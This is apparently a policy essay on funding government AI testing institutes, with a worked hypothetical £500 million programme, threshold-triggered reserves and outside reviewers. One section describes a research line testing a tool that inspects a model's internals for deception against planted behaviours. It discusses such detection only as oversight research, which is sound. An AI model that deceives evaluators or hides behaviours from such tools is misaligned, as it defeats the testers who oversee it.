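A programme director who can move money within a month will be using criteria that are still roughly right, and can stop a weak project before it gains supporters. ARIA's cancellation of its £18 million award shows how quickly a small body can act when its director changes his mind.

The same few people then start, judge and stop projects, and may protect their favourites. Delegation also gives power to whoever appoints the director. CAISI had three heads, including an acting one, between April and July 2026, so control of a gate run by its director would have changed twice in four months.

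Grants raise the same worry. At a hearing, Democrats produced a chart that they said came from inside the US National Science Foundation, which funds university research. It referred to coordination with the White House "outside of workflow". Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, denied that the White House influences which proposals get money, as FedScoop's *OSTP's Kratsios denies White House influence over NSF grants decisions* reports. The dispute would be easier to settle if each funding decision came with a named decision-maker and written reasons. Capping how much money a director can move alone, and auditing a sample of decisions afterwards, would keep most of the speed.

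### Money that waits for a threshold

A government could set aside a reserve and release it when AI models cross a stated level of capability. IFP makes a related proposal for the pace of AI research, in which policymakers would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and encourage companies to move resources elsewhere if a threshold is crossed. IFP hopes this would help people with different forecasts agree. The argument works at least as well for budgets, because someone who thinks progress will stall can vote for a reserve they believe will never be spent.

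The main difficulty is deciding when models have crossed the threshold. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks show its Mythos models starting a new, steeper trend, while Epoch's independent benchmarks showed no speed-up as of August 2026. A reserve tied to Anthropic's benchmarks might have paid out when one tied to Epoch's did not.

A single success is a poor trigger for releasing money because it can be due to chance. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of only one in 20 would succeed at least once in ten attempts about 40 per cent of the time. An institute that would receive the money should not be the only one to run the test.

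Finance ministries dislike idle money, and a contingent reserve in the US might also count against a cap on CAISI's authorisation. Two people familiar with the House science committee's talks told Transformer that a procedural rule had stopped members from raising that authorisation above $20 million. Obernolte had also explained publicly that nobody yet knew the right figure.

### Reviewers from outside, and expiry by default

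Reviewers appointed by the legislature or its auditor don't depend on the ministers whose programme they judge. In Britain the head of the National Audit Office (NAO), an officer of the House of Commons, could appoint them. The NAO can't question the merits of government policy, but it could judge whether a programme had met its own criteria. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could review a programme but could not decide whether to release its next round of money. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the head of GAO decide on spending cuts, because Congress can remove that official.

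Auditors would need specialist help and access to information to judge an AI test. In October 2026, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that the Commerce Department had not formally replied to any of her oversight requests in nearly two years (House Science Committee Democrats, *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). She is expected to lead the committee once Democrats take control in January (FedScoop, *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, 2026). A committee's leader can usually issue subpoenas, which a minority member can't do alone. But a reviewer's access should not depend on an election, so a programme's founding law should give reviewers the right to see every assessment, including the secret ones.

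Weak programmes tend to continue because stopping them takes effort. Automatic expiry means supporters have to make the case for renewal. But it also lets officials who dislike a programme's findings end it by doing nothing, and staff start looking for other jobs a year before the expiry date. Expiry suits a construction project, where the next tranche can lapse if no one approves it in time, but not a testing team, which a government will need for as long as companies release new models.

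### A hypothetical £500 million programme

Suppose the British government decides to spend £500 million over five years on testing and research. The figures in this example are invented. The budget has separate lines for staff, grants, a secure test facility and a reserve.

| Part | Tranches | Criteria for release | Reviewer | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, £200 million | £40 million a year | None, but the institute publishes yearly results on speed, blind trials and faults fixed | Panel appointed by the head of the NAO | Two poor reviews in a row cost the director the job; any budget cut needs a year's notice |
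| Grants, £120 million | £24 million for six research lines, then £60 million for up to four of them; £36 million for small open awards | After 18 months, the method finds at least 50 of 100 planted behaviours in a recent model the team has not seen, and beats a simple alternative | Researchers who receive no money from the programme | A line that misses ends with six months' wages |
| Facility, £130 million | £10 million for a prototype, £40 million for the building, £80 million for chips and fitting out | Hackers fail to steal a model in six weeks, tests run at half normal speed or better, and the expected total is at most £156 million | Outside cost estimators and hackers hired by the NAO panel | Work pauses, and the project closes unless the Treasury publishes a new decision within 60 days |
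| Reserve, £50 million | Two releases of £20 million, and £10 million at the director's discretion | An open-weight model, which anyone can download, completes a simulated network attack in at least 10 of 20 attempts | Two testing institutes, one of them foreign | Money left after five years returns to the Treasury |

Gates control £220 million, or 44 per cent of the total. A senior Treasury official who had no part in approving the programme decides at each gate whether to release the money, and must publish reasons for overruling the reviewers. The programme's director serves a five-year term, and a minister who removes the director early must explain why to Parliament. The institute publishes each assessment within 30 days unless a minister gives the NAO panel a written security objection, and the panel always sees the full text. Parliament could repeal any of these rules, but it would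 have to do so in public.

The £130 million for the facility is the planners' £100 million estimate plus 30 per cent to allow for past overruns on similar projects. The total is within the American memo's range for set-up costs.

### The facility overruns by 40 per cent

A 40 per cent overrun raises the cost of the facility from £130 million to £182 million. The government's best response depends on when the estimators discover the overrun. Suppose the finished facility would be worth £150 million.

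If they find the overrun at the first gate, after £10 million of spending, finishing the building would cost another £172 million. The government should stop, because the building is worth only £150 million. If they find the same overrun at the second gate, after £50 million of spending, finishing would cost another £132 million. The government should then finish the building, because it would gain £18 million by doing so, while closing the project would cost perhaps £5 million in compensation to contractors.

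The estimate exceeds the £156 million limit at either gate, so work pauses and the Treasury official has 60 days. At the second gate, finishing looks better than closing, but the pause is still useful because closing becomes the better choice if the remaining cost rises by more than about 17 per cent, to above £155 million. That may well happen, since the estimate has already grown by 40 per cent. Buying fewer chips would not bring the total under the limit. If chips make up £30 million of the remaining cost, buying half as many saves £15 million and leaves the total at £167 million.

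The overrun cannot come out of the other budget lines. The extra £52 million equals more than 15 months of staff funding, so without that rule the institute might end up with a secure building and too few people to use it.

If the official closes the project, £75 million is left after the compensation. The programme keeps half of it to rent secure computing elsewhere, so its director loses less by admitting failure. But without a secure site of their own, the testers might be unable to hold copies of the most sensitive models, and would have to test them through the companies' systems or not at all.

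### A research line fails

The programme funds six research lines at £4 million each, in parallel, as Operation Warp Speed did with vaccines. One team has built a tool that examines a model's internals for signs of deception. After 18 months, an outside laboratory tests the tool on a model released that spring, and the tool finds 31 of the 100 planted behaviours. A much cheaper method, in which a second model reads the first one's answers, finds 35.

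A research line that fails the gate ends. The government has spent £4 million on it and pays perhaps another £1 million in wages while the researchers publish what went wrong and look for other work, but it avoids spending the £15 million that the line would have received in the second phase. If only two of the six lines pass, the £30 million set aside for two more goes to a new call for proposals, because a rule that four lines must continue would turn the gate into a ranking and fund two lines that had failed.

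Testers need a tool for the models companies are releasing now, so the team can't justify continuing by showing that its tool worked well on the models that existed when it began. A better objection is that 18 months is too short to judge an idea that may need five years. Some good research will fail this gate, which is partly why the small open awards exist. The team can apply for one with a revised plan.

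A gate could also pass a tool that detects planted behaviours but misses real ones. The second phase should therefore pay for trials on real models, where nobody knows the answer beforehand.

### A sudden jump in capability

In May of the third year, a company releases an open-weight model that completes the simulated attack in 16 of 20 attempts. The attack is harder than The Last Ones, because the NAO panel has replaced the test each year. The programme's testers report the result within a week, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3, and the foreign institute confirms it a week later. The Treasury has released £20 million by early June.

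Without the reserve, the institute would have had to wait about nine months for the Supplementary Estimates, towards the end of the financial year. At AISI's doubling rate, models would by then be completing tasks more than four times as long.

The trigger covers only open-weight models because the institutes can test them without a company's permission. A trigger that covered every model would also have released the money on the first day, since the best commercial models were already completing The Last Ones more than half the time in 2026.

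The director can rent 512 advanced chips for a year for roughly £8 million to £13 million at the prices assumed earlier, and hire contractors with the rest of the money. A fortnight is too short to recruit or train experienced evaluators, so the existing staff do most of the extra work and drop their routine assessments. This is a reason to guarantee their pay in ordinary years.

The jump also affects the other gates. The facility's prototype passed its test against hackers who did not have the new model, so the hackers repeat the six-week attack with the model's help before the Treasury releases the £80 million for chips and fitting out. The grant reviewers plant their next set of behaviours in the new model.

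A trigger written for cyberattacks would not cover a jump in another ability, such as designing viruses. The director could spend the £10 million discretionary part, with written reasons, while the panel drafted a new trigger. A second jump in cyberattack ability could come within months. Only that £10 million would then remain, and the director would have to ask ministers for more through the ordinary budget.
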